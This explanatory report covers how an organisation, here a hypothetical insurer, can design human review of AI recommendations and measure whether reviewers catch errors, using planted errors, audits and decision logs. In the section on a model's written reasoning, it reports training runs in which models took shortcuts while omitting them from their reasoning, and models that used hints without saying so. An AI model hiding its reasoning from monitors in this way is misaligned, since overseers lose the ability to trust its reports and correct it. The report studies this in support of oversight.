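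*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compiled 29 tests from earlier studies and checked whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In 24 of the tests, the explanation did not allow verification, usually because it only showed which features had influenced the AI. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of these 24, and in those three, so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five tests where the explanation did allow verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

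The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when they already knew the results. The five successes also came from tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, where an answer is easy to confirm once someone points to the evidence. Fok and Weld accept that most tasks are not like this. A reviewer can quickly confirm what clause 12 says about locks, but cannot settle from a citation whether a customer took "reasonable care".

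*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this more directly by varying how much effort a check took. In five experiments, a total of 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

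In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the route made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes, participants who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often. Following a highlighted route through a large maze takes far less effort than searching for the way out, while a small maze is easy to solve without help.

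The format of the explanation mattered too. Participants who saw the route as a written list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who had no explanation. Those who saw a highlighted route that changed colour after crossing a wall accepted none, although only 15 people tried that version. In another experiment, with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. These results fit the incentive calculation for reviewers.

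The insurer would therefore probably do better to give the reviewer a link to clause 12 of the policy, with the relevant sentence marked, than to describe the clause in a paragraph. But the maze experiments made checking unusually easy, because every wrong suggestion had a visible fault. A refusal can quote a clause accurately and leave out an exception printed directly below it, so the link should open the whole page.

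A network's decision can be right even when its stated reason fails a check. Fok and Weld note that an impossible route through a maze doesn't rule out other routes. Similarly, if clause 12 turns out not to apply to the bicycle, the network's stated reason is wrong, but the claim might still fail because the policy had lapsed. The reviewer has to look for such possibilities in their own reading of the file.

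Explanations can do harm if they persuade people without helping them check the AI's answer. In Xu's skin experiment, fluent explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations raise average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 62 percent of the time. A manager who looked only at average accuracy would probably keep them, even though they made laypeople worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is what the insurer employs reviewers to do.

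Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as evidence. If the same is true in insurance, a reviewer in their first month needs more protection from fluent explanations than one with ten years of claims experience.

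For this purpose, the evidence on the screen doesn't have to show how the network reached its recommendation. Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning largely irrelevant to the quality of a decision. Clause 12 means the same thing whether or not it influenced the network. The insurer could therefore use a separate search tool to find the passages, provided the screen presents them as evidence about the claim and not as the network's reasons.

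A tool that searches only for grounds to refuse a claim will often find some. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a similar objection to existing forms of cognitive forcing, which make people engage with the decision but still give them only information that supports the machine's choice. For the bicycle claim, the tool should also search for passages that favour payment, such as the receipt for an approved lock.

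### The model's written reasoning

If the insurer uses a language model, reviewers may be able to read the reasoning it wrote before its answer. The reasoning often mentions specific facts that a reviewer can check, but training can make it leave out more of what affected the answer.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The following figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent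 to 36.4 percent, so a person who relied on the written reasoning to find them would have missed more than a third by the end.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so its percentages don't apply to a product the insurer might buy. Google uses the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The insurer should ask its vendor whether training rewarded or penalised anything in the model's written reasoning.

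Models can also leave things out for other reasons. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports tests in which researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

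A reviewer can still use written reasoning to find facts worth checking. If the reasoning includes a claim that the customer reported the theft 12 days late, the reviewer can check the date on the police report. But the reviewer can't conclude that the customer's district had no influence on the recommendation just because it isn't mentioned. A long, fluent argument may also persuade people who don't check it, so the insurer has good reason to leave the full text off the main screen and show only the facts cited in it, each linked to its source.

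### Confidence scores, warnings and nudges

A screen can also be designed to alert reviewers when they should be suspicious, most simply by displaying the AI's own confidence. One version of the meal experiment did this whenever the AI was unsure, but those participants did not perform significantly better than participants who saw only the explanation.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more promising result from a 2026 randomised trial. A nudge influences people by changing how choices appear, without removing any option. The trial's 72 physicians, all trained to use AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

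Physicians in the treatment group read how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each recommendation on the case in front of them, they also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in, and the treatment group averaged 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

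If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on each. But the interval is wide, so the true benefit could be quite small. The treatment group received both parts of the nudge, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because a general accuracy figure is the same for every case and a physician can't use it to identify the three wrong recommendations. In the heart-sound trial, a high figure may even have made participants doubt themselves.

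The light's value also depends on whether the other models make the same mistakes. Researchers planted the errors in this trial, and planted errors may be easier for other models to spot than the errors a model makes on its own. If the insurer's network misreads a receipt because the scan is blurred, three other models may misread it too.

Suppose the insurer adds such a light to the 2,500 recommended refusals, and it turns red for 120 of the 200 wrong ones and 230 of the 2,300 right ones. About one in three red lights would mark a wrong refusal, which is a strong reason to look again. But the other 80 wrong refusals would get a green light, and reviewers might examine them less carefully than they would with no light. Showing only the red lights might reduce this false reassurance, though reviewers could soon learn that an unmarked claim is one that would have had a green light.

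General warnings are easier to produce, and their wording can matter, as the experiment with "20% wrong" and "80% correct" showed. But a reviewer who sees the same sentence above 60 claims a day will probably stop reading it. The insurer can make a warning more useful by showing it only when it applies to the file. For example, "The network often misreads handwritten dates" could appear only when the form is handwritten.

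### A review screen for the bicycle claim

The table shows one possible screen. The experiments tested its parts separately, on meals, mazes and medical cases, so combining them is a matter of judgement.

| Step | On the bicycle claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source documents | The form, receipt, police report, photographs and policy appear without a recommendation, score or coloured light | Evidence that people defer more when advice comes first, including physicians in Xu's experiment |
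| Record a verdict | The reviewer enters "pay" and a one-sentence reason, which the software then locks | Mixed evidence: forcing helped in the meal task, but judging first did not help in the heart-sound trial |
| See the network's verdict and the evidence | "Refuse" appears, with clause 12 and photograph 2 open and the lock receipt beside them | Evidence from mazes and other tasks that people benefit when checking is easy; showing evidence for both verdicts is a judgement |
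| See a warning, if there is one | A red light shows that other models doubt the refusal | One trial with 72 physicians, who saw the light alongside the recommendation |
| Decide and give a reason | The reviewer confirms or changes the verdict and cites the document that settled it | Judgement |

To save time, the screen can skip the third and fourth steps when the reviewer and the network agree. But a reviewer will soon notice that "refuse" leads straight to the next claim while "pay" leads to more work. The insurer can reduce the temptation to agree by asking for a reason of the same length for either verdict. It can also set aside separate time for disagreements, so that they don't count against the reviewer's daily target.

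The final step should require more than a click on "confirm". In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people tried a system that drafts reviews of scientific literature and requires human approval at several points. After about 15 minutes, 35 percent reported high trust in its summaries without additional human checking. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to report more of this trust. The study asked about attitudes and did not measure whether anyone checked, but it suggests that a compulsory approval step does not by itself make people see a need for checking. Islam and colleagues recommend that designers deliberately choose how much verification each step involves.

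One way to require some verification is to ask the reviewer which document settled the matter. Suppose the reviewer opens clause 12 and finds, two lines below the marked sentence, that a fence set in the ground counts as a fixed object. Photograph 2 shows posts in concrete. The reviewer keeps the verdict "pay" and writes, "Clause 12 includes fences set in the ground; see the posts in photograph 2." A colleague can check that reason in less than a minute, but would have to reread the file to check "I disagree with the system".

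## Measuring whether the review catches errors

A reviewer who cites the fence posts in photograph 2 has looked at the file, but the insurer still doesn't know how often its reviewers are right, or whether its customers would receive fewer wrong decisions if it followed the network without review. To find out, it has to decide what counts as success and then test the review against that standard.

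### What counts as success

Schlicker and colleagues propose that human oversight succeeds if people working with an AI do better than the AI alone or no worse than people without it. Each criterion can hold without the other. Suppose the insurer's reviewers are right on 92 percent of claims when they work alone, the network is right on 96 percent, and reviewers who see its recommendations are right on 94 percent. The network has helped the reviewers, but the insurer would make fewer mistakes by following it on every claim. Now suppose a faulty update reduces the network's accuracy to 80 percent and that of reviewers who use it to 88 percent. The reviewers are correcting many of its errors, but they would be right more often without it. In the heart-sound trial, participants did worse than the AI while it was reliable, and worse than unaided people once it malfunctioned.

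The right comparison depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. If the insurer would follow the network automatically, the review has to beat the network, but if people would decide every claim by hand, the review only has to match their decisions. An insurer that could do either should want the review to beat both, which is a demanding standard. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The paper therefore treats the success rate of human review as a quantity to measure, or at least to state openly as an assumption.

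*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) recommends that EU law require such a test for every high-risk use. The simplest version compares what happened under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Walter argues that nobody should rely on oversight that fails to prevent harm or makes it worse.

Counting errors is not enough, because some do more harm than others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. It also distinguishes detecting the AI's errors from synergy, a more demanding goal in which people correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone. A reviewer may catch many errors and still fall well short of that goal.

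### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose the reviewers in the earlier design, who check all 10,000 claims, have a catch rate of 30 percent and a false-overturn rate of 2 percent.

| Network's recommendation | Claims | Changed by reviewers | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| Right | 9,600 | 192 | 192 |
| Total | 10,000 | 312 | 472 |

Without any review, 400 decisions would have been wrong. The reviewers increased that number even though they changed only one in 50 of the right recommendations, because there were 24 times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

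Review reduces the number of errors only if it corrects more than it creates:

catch rate × error rate > false-overturn rate × (1 − error rate)

With the insurer's figures, the catch rate has to exceed 0.02 × 0.96 ÷ 0.04 = 0.48, or 48 percent.

This condition is harder to meet when the network is more accurate. If the network were wrong on only 1 percent of claims, reviewers with a 2 percent false-overturn rate would have to catch 198 percent of the errors, which is impossible. Reviewers who caught 55 percent of the errors would have to keep their false-overturn rate below about 0.56 percent. A useful review may therefore become harmful if the insurer buys a better network and leaves the review unchanged.

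A catch rate of 30 percent is not unusually low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked patient messages drafted by AI. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the error was a false statement or an omission.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured both rates for experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and with 10 percent of the correct ratings. Reviewers who overturned AI outputs at those rates would reduce the number of errors only if more than about 18 percent of the outputs were wrong. However, the experts often didn't act on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21 percent of cases with a planted error and 17 percent of cases without one. An organisation should therefore count the decisions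 that reviewers change, not the outputs they say look doubtful.

If some errors do more harm than others, the insurer can multiply each side of the condition by the average cost of the errors on that side. Suppose the 120 errors that reviewers correct would have cost €600 each, and the 192 they create cost €300 each. The review then prevents €72,000 of harm and causes €57,600, so it may be worth having even though it increases the number of wrong decisions. These costs should include the harm to customers, because counting only the insurer's own costs would make every wrong refusal look like a saving.

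### Why approval rates mislead

The reviewers in the example approve 9,688 of the 10,000 recommendations, or 96.9 percent. Perfect reviewers would change exactly the 400 wrong ones and approve 96 percent. A manager who sees only these two rates could conclude that the reviewers are nearly perfect, because approval rates do not show which recommendations the reviewers changed. A reviewer who overturned 400 recommendations at random would also approve 96 percent, but would correct only about 16 errors and create about 384.

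*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing a very low override rate with the system's measured error rate, since someone who never overrides a system known to make mistakes "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that a checklist is easy to use but may lead an assessor to approve oversight that doesn't work. Testing whether people detect wrong outputs takes expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace. As one compromise, they suggest using a checklist first and adding a test where the answers aren't clear enough. An insurer that wants to know what share of wrong outputs its reviewers catch will need the test.

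### Telling skill from strictness

If a test counts only caught errors, reviewers can pass it by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and counting how many of them people wrongly change. It then uses signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, to measure separately how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much suspicion they need before they act.

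If H is the catch rate, F is the false-overturn rate and z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer who can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones has a sensitivity of zero. A positive criterion means the reviewer is reluctant to overturn outputs, and a negative one means they overturn them readily. For the insurer's reviewers, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so their sensitivity is about 1.5 and their criterion about 1.3. They have some skill at telling correct outputs from wrong ones and are fairly reluctant to overturn them.

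Urging these reviewers to be more suspicious would make the results worse, according to the simplest version of the model, because errors are so rare that most of the extra overrides would be mistakes. They would make the fewest errors by intervening much less often. They would then correct fewer than 40 errors a month and create just over 20, leaving about 384 wrong decisions instead of 400, which is only a small improvement. To do much better, they would need to get better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, for example through clearer evidence on the screen or more time per file.

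The formulas don't work if a reviewer catches all or none of the errors in a test, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95 percent.

### Planted errors

Planted errors let the insurer calculate a catch rate, because it knows in advance which of these outputs are wrong.

Airports have tested security officers with threat image projection systems for years. These systems add an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, record whether the officer notices, and give the officer immediate feedback. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum score to take further training and pass a test before they screen bags again.

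In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones to the routine workload of an American hospital over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported noticing anything unusual about the added cases. They missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half of the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

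This is an example of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Experts were affected about as much as novices. Small studies tended to find larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

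All of these people were searching images, which is a different task from reading an insurance file. The results are still a good reason not to measure the catch rate in a training session where half of the recommendations are wrong. The insurer should spread its planted errors thinly through ordinary work. Adding 60 errors a month to the 10,000 real claims raises the share of wrong recommendations from 4 to about 4.6 percent and takes six hours of the reviewers' time.

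Suppose the reviewers correct 33 of the 60, or 55 percent. That is above the 48 percent the insurer needs, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 67 percent, so the true catch rate could easily be too low. If they correct 132 of 240, which is also 55 percent, the interval narrows to about 49 to 61 percent. The insurer could reach 240 by planting 60 a month for four months, provided that neither the reviewers nor the claims change much over that time.

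Even the larger test is less conclusive than it looks, because the required catch rate of 48 percent assumes a false-overturn rate of 2 percent. If the false-overturn rate were 2.5 percent, reviewers would need to catch 60 percent of the errors. Small false-overturn rates are hard to measure. If reviewers wrongly changed 12 of 600 correct recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.5 percent, and the required catch rate from about 30 to more than 80 percent.

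### Making planted errors realistic

Planted errors that are easier to notice than real ones make reviewers look better than they are. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29 percent of the planted errors when the AI's rating was two points off, 41 percent when it was three points off and 55 percent when it was four. The insurer could therefore raise or lower its reported catch rate by choosing how obvious to make its planted errors.

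In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 security officers to rate 600 projected images from the airport where they worked. The officers judged about a third unrealistic. Some bombs seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide one. Officers at the airport detected 88 percent of the projected threats, which probably overstates how many real ones they would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, so unrealistic images alone can't explain the gap.

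Scores on projected images are still useful for comparing people, because officers who do well on them also tend to do well on a separate certification test. The insurer can likewise use planted errors to see which reviewer needs help, or whether a new screen works better than the old one, even if it can't fully trust the catch rate.

The most realistic planted errors are copies of the network's own past mistakes. The insurer can take these from its blind samples, change the names and dates, and put them back in the queue with the original wrong recommendation. If it takes them only from successful appeals, it will test reviewers mainly on errors that customers noticed. Invented errors can fill some of the gaps. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on short financial reports, planted figures from the wrong period, figures from another company and numbers with two digits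 swapped, all of which a quick reader might accept. But *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, which used 127 invented errors, warns that these can't capture the full variety of real ones. The researchers also examined 800 ordinary reports and found that omissions were the most common kind of error. If an insurer plants only wrong dates and wrong sums, it won't learn whether its reviewers notice a missing document.

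Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in only 10 percent of the real trials, and students found more of these Ts when the researchers added extra trials with known targets and feedback. In another experiment, where the targets were Ts and Os, the benefit was greater for the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials. If the same happens with claims, planting lapsed policies will make reviewers better at noticing lapsed policies but barely improve their handling of bicycle locks. The insurer should vary the errors it plants, and should not assume that the catch rate will stay the same if it stops planting them.

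Planting errors is also not necessarily more effective than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen the images.

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, especially if the errors share a typeface, a claim number range or a photograph. The insurer can ask reviewers to report any claim they think is a test, and stop using the designs they identify. It should tell reviewers that it plants errors and how it uses the results, but not when or where it plants them.

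Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they had been right made them even more reluctant to report rare targets, perhaps because it kept reminding them that there was usually nothing to find. Summaries after a block of cases showed no such effect, but all that evidence came from one publication. Walter, however, describes an experiment in which feedback on past decisions improved people's performance with an algorithm. The insurer could tell reviewers at once when they miss a planted error and give them a monthly summary of everything else.

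Finally, a planted error must never reach a customer. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and kept them out of the official records. The insurer can do the same by giving each planted claim a hidden mark that stops the payment system from sending money or letters, whatever the reviewer decides. It should also remove these claims from its statistics and from any data it sends the vendor for training. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends regularly simulating anomalies where this doesn't affect individuals or harm the operators' performance.

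*Human review*, from the UK regulator ICO, suggests a variation that tests whether reviewers stick to their verdicts. In these "mystery shopping" exercises, reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. At the insurer, a reviewer who enters "pay" might see a plausible but mistaken argument for refusal. If most reviewers then change their verdict, their disagreement offers customers little protection.

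### Blind second review

Planted errors show what reviewers can catch, but the insurer also needs to know whether they catch errors in real claims. To find out, an assessor can decide a random sample of those claims again without seeing the network's recommendation or the first reviewer's verdict, since either could influence the new decision. Evans and colleagues report that when experts look back at earlier mammograms to count missed cancers, their estimates range from 10 to 35 percent, and that the result depends on whether they already know that a cancer was found later.

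A random sample is an expensive way to find out whether the review does more good than harm, because the sample has to be large. In the example, the insurer would need many thousands of claims to distinguish the 4.7 percent error rate with review from the 4 percent rate without it.

The organisation can get the answer much sooner by sampling only the overrides. If a claim has just two possible verdicts, every override either corrects an error or creates one, and every approval leaves the AI's verdict unchanged. The review therefore reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose the assessor checks 100 of the month's 312 overrides, mixed with other claims so that the assessor can't tell which were overridden, and agrees with 38. The true share of correct overrides is then very likely between 29 and 48 percent. After ten hours of checking, the organisation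 has learned that the review creates more errors than it corrects, which it could not have learned from 60 planted errors.

This shortcut doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed. A reviewer who made only one override in a month, and was right, would get a perfect score. The insurer needs the planted errors or a random sample to measure missed errors.

### What the decision log can show

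If the review screen requires a verdict before showing the recommendation, the log will contain the reviewer's first verdict, the network's output and the final verdict for each claim. Once an assessor has supplied reference decisions for a sample, the insurer can calculate everything it needs for both of Schlicker's criteria: the accuracy of the reviewers alone, the network alone, and the two together.

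The log can also show whether reviewers change their minds for good reasons. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes the cases where a person's first verdict differs from the AI's, and calculates how often people switch when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the insurer's sample contains 100 such disagreements, and the network was right in 70 of them. If reviewers switched in 42 of those 70 and in 15 of the other 30, they accepted 60 percent of the good advice and 50 percent of the bad, so they were only slightly more likely to switch when the network was right.

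An organisation that doesn't record first verdicts can estimate the acceptance rate more roughly by giving the same files to two groups, one with the AI's advice and one without. If 60 percent of the group without advice would pay a claim, and 80 percent of the other group would pay it after the AI recommends payment, the advice raised that share by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 50 percent.

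First verdicts fairly measure reviewers' unaided skill only if they are more than quick guesses. The EDPS recommends periodically testing people without the system's support. The insurer could do this with a few dozen claims, without ever showing reviewers the system's recommendation.

The same checklist suggests auditing a set proportion of decisions, such as 10 percent, and including different kinds of outcome. For the insurer, that would mean 1,000 claims and 100 hours a month, more than a third of its reviewers' time. A percentage is easy to put in a policy, but the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of cases sampled, not on their share of the total. At 10 percent, a company with 500 claims a month would check only 50 and learn very little, and a company with a million would check 100,000, which is rarely necessary.

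### What an audit without errors proves

If the insurer pays 7,500 claims automatically, its monthly audit of 200 is the main check on them. Even if the audit finds no errors, the insurer can't conclude that all 7,500 payments were right.

If a share p of the payments is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n payments contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest plausible p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is close to 3 ÷ n for reasonably large samples. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a sample of 200 payments contains no errors, the rule gives 1.5 percent, so up to about 112 of the 7,500 payments could be wrong.

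The same rule applies to *Counting the Bandages*, which reports a set of 120 AI drafts in which every figure was correct. If those drafts were a random sample, up to 2.5 percent of similar drafts could still contain an error.

To be confident that fewer than one automatic payment in 1,000 is wrong, the insurer would need to check about 3,000 payments and find no errors, which would take 300 hours. It could spread the checks over 15 months, but only if the network and the claims stayed much the same. The sample also has to be random. Two hundred payments from the week after one storm resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than 200 spread over the month.

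If the audit finds the expected five errors, the estimated error rate is 2.5 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 6 percent, or about 80 to 430 wrong payments a month. An audit this precise can detect a disastrous error rate but not a modest improvement.

### Groups of customers and kinds of error

A review can help some customers and harm others without this showing in the average. In the insurer's case, 160 of the network's 400 errors affect the 2,000 customers who filled in the form in a second language. Suppose reviewers have a catch rate of 30 percent and a false-overturn rate of 2 percent for both these customers and the rest.

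| Customers | Errors before review | Corrected | Created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second language | 160 | 48 | 37 | 149 |
| All others | 240 | 72 | 155 | 323 |

The review slightly helps second-language customers, for whom 8 percent of recommendations are wrong, and considerably harms the other customers, for whom only 3 percent are wrong. To correct as many errors as it introduces, the review must catch 23 percent of the wrong recommendations for second-language customers and 65 percent for the others.

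Catch rates may also differ between groups. If the insurer plants 60 errors, only about 12 would concern second-language customers, and the difference between catching six and catching eight of those could easily be chance. The insurer can plant more errors in cases from the groups it is worried about, as long as it reports those groups' results separately.

The measurement should also separate wrong refusals from wrong payments. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to correct a mark of 5 out of 10 that was plainly wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. Some were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. When the mark was too low, teachers who were told it came from an AI ended up 0.3 points (22 percent) further from the fair mark than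 those who were told it came from a colleague. When the mark was too high, the source made no clear difference.

Each teacher marked only one exercise, and insurance claims reviewers may behave differently. But if people are less likely to correct an AI that is too strict than one that is too lenient, an insurer whose planted test errors are mostly wrong payments will overestimate how well its reviewers catch wrong refusals.

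### Watching for change

A good result in March is weak evidence about October if the vendor has updated the network, a reviewer has left or customers have started to send different documents. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, describe an AI system that looked for cancer in images of 100 cell samples. With smartphone photographs of the same samples instead of scanner images, its score for telling cancerous samples from benign ones fell from 0.978 to 0.895, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. An insurer that lets customers photograph receipts in a new app could have the same problem.

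Some warning signs can be detected without reference decisions. The insurer can track the share of claims the network refuses, the mix of claim types, and the share of documents that are photographed or handwritten, both overall and for each group of customers. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed than doctors to notice such shifts. Gaube and colleagues recommend a separate layer of oversight in which people review combined results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. If the network refused 25 percent of claims last month and refuses 32 percent this month, someone should find out why before customers start to appeal.

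Monthly catch rates will vary by chance, so the insurer should decide in advance how large a drop to respond to. If reviewers usually catch 33 of 60 planted errors, they will catch 25 or fewer in about one month in 40 even if nothing has changed. It is reasonable to look into the cause when the count falls that low. A count of 21 or fewer would be so unlikely by chance that the insurer should act at once.

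### When the reference decision is wrong

All these figures are calculated as if the assessor's verdict were correct. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how public bodies test AI, points out that the human labels it uses as correct answers are judgements and may be wrong. The assessor's mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 1 percent of automatic payments are wrong and the assessor misjudges 2 percent of all payments. The audit's measured error rate will then be about 3 percent, and two-thirds of the payments marked as wrong will be correct.

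The insurer can have a second assessor review every claim where the first disagrees with the decision. This removes many false alarms but doesn't reveal errors the first assessor missed. If assessors recognise only 80 percent of wrong payments, up to about 1.9 percent of payments could still be wrong after an audit of 200 finds no errors, compared with 1.5 percent if assessors recognised every error. The second assessor should therefore also check some claims where the first agreed with the decision.

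Using another AI system as the assessor would be cheaper, but it may repeat the network's mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* makes this point about its own test, where all the configurations came from one family of models, so their agreement was not independent evidence. For some requirements, there is no agreed answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't satisfy at the same time. The insurer has to choose a definition before it can say whether its reviewers caught an unfair decision.

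### Results that should lead to action

Measurement protects customers only if someone has to respond to a bad result. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The ICO similarly expects organisations to document their target accuracy, error tolerance and sample sizes. It is best to set these limits before anyone has seen results they might want to explain away.

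The table gives possible limits for the insurer. They follow from the invented figures, and another organisation would need its own.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One reviewer misses far more planted errors than the other on similar claims | Train that reviewer, who returns to full duties after passing a test |
| Both reviewers keep missing the same kind of error | Redesign the screen, or give those claims to a specialist |
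| No more than 40 of 100 sampled overrides are right | Have a second person confirm overrides before they take effect |
| Reviewers catch 21 or fewer of 60 planted errors, when 33 is usual | Have a second person read refusals until somebody has found the cause |
| An audit of 200 automatic payments finds 11 or more errors, when about five is usual | Lower the limit for automatic payment, or suspend it for the claims affected |
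| The network's error rate is clearly higher for one group of customers | Have people decide that group's claims without a recommendation while the vendor retrains the network |
| The network's error rate exceeds the agreed tolerance after an update | Restore the previous version or suspend the network |

The insurer should also repeat the tests after every major update, because reviewers who have learned to recognise the old version's mistakes may miss different ones in the new version.

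Suspending a system is difficult for an organisation that depends on it. If the insurer switched off the network, 10,000 claims a month would go to reviewers who have time for 2,700. The ICO suggests planning a fallback in advance, such as a partly manual process, and agreeing how long it will last while developers fix the fault. The insurer could start by suspending the network for one kind of claim. If hail damage accounts for 500 claims a month, deciding them by hand would take 50 hours, which overtime or temporary staff could cover for a few weeks.

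Reviewers may notice a serious fault before it appears in any monthly figure. The EDPS recommends giving them formal authority to halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. If reviewers have daily targets, that protection has to cover claims left unfinished because of a false alarm.

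## Tracing and correcting a wrong outcome

Halting a system prevents new errors, but it doesn't help a customer whose claim an insurer has already refused. Suppose a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen and ruins a €2,400 floor. Her policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. The insurer writes to her that the damage developed gradually and refuses her claim. She complains that her plumber's report, which was already in the file, describes a joint that split overnight.

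An assessor who hasn't seen the network's recommendation or the reviewer's verdict reads the file and decides that the customer is right. The insurer should pay her at once, even if it doesn't yet know what went wrong. The investigation that follows is mainly for other customers who may have had the same problem but not complained.

### The record of one claim

The insurer can reconstruct the refusal only from what it saved at the time.

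| Record | What it contains for this claim |
|---|---|
| Input | All five documents, including the plumber's report, exactly as the network received them |
| System version | The version installed in March |
| Output | "Refuse", with 71 percent confidence |
| What the reviewer saw | The file first, then the recommendation beside a photograph of a water stain |
| First and final verdict | "Pay", then "refuse" |
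| Reason | "Stain suggests a slow leak" |
| Time spent | Four minutes before seeing the recommendation, 20 seconds after |

The reviewer read the file, reached the right answer and gave it up within 20 seconds. The insurer therefore has to investigate both why the network recommended refusal and why the reviewer changed their answer. If the insurer had kept only the final verdict, the reviewer and the network would have appeared to agree from the start.

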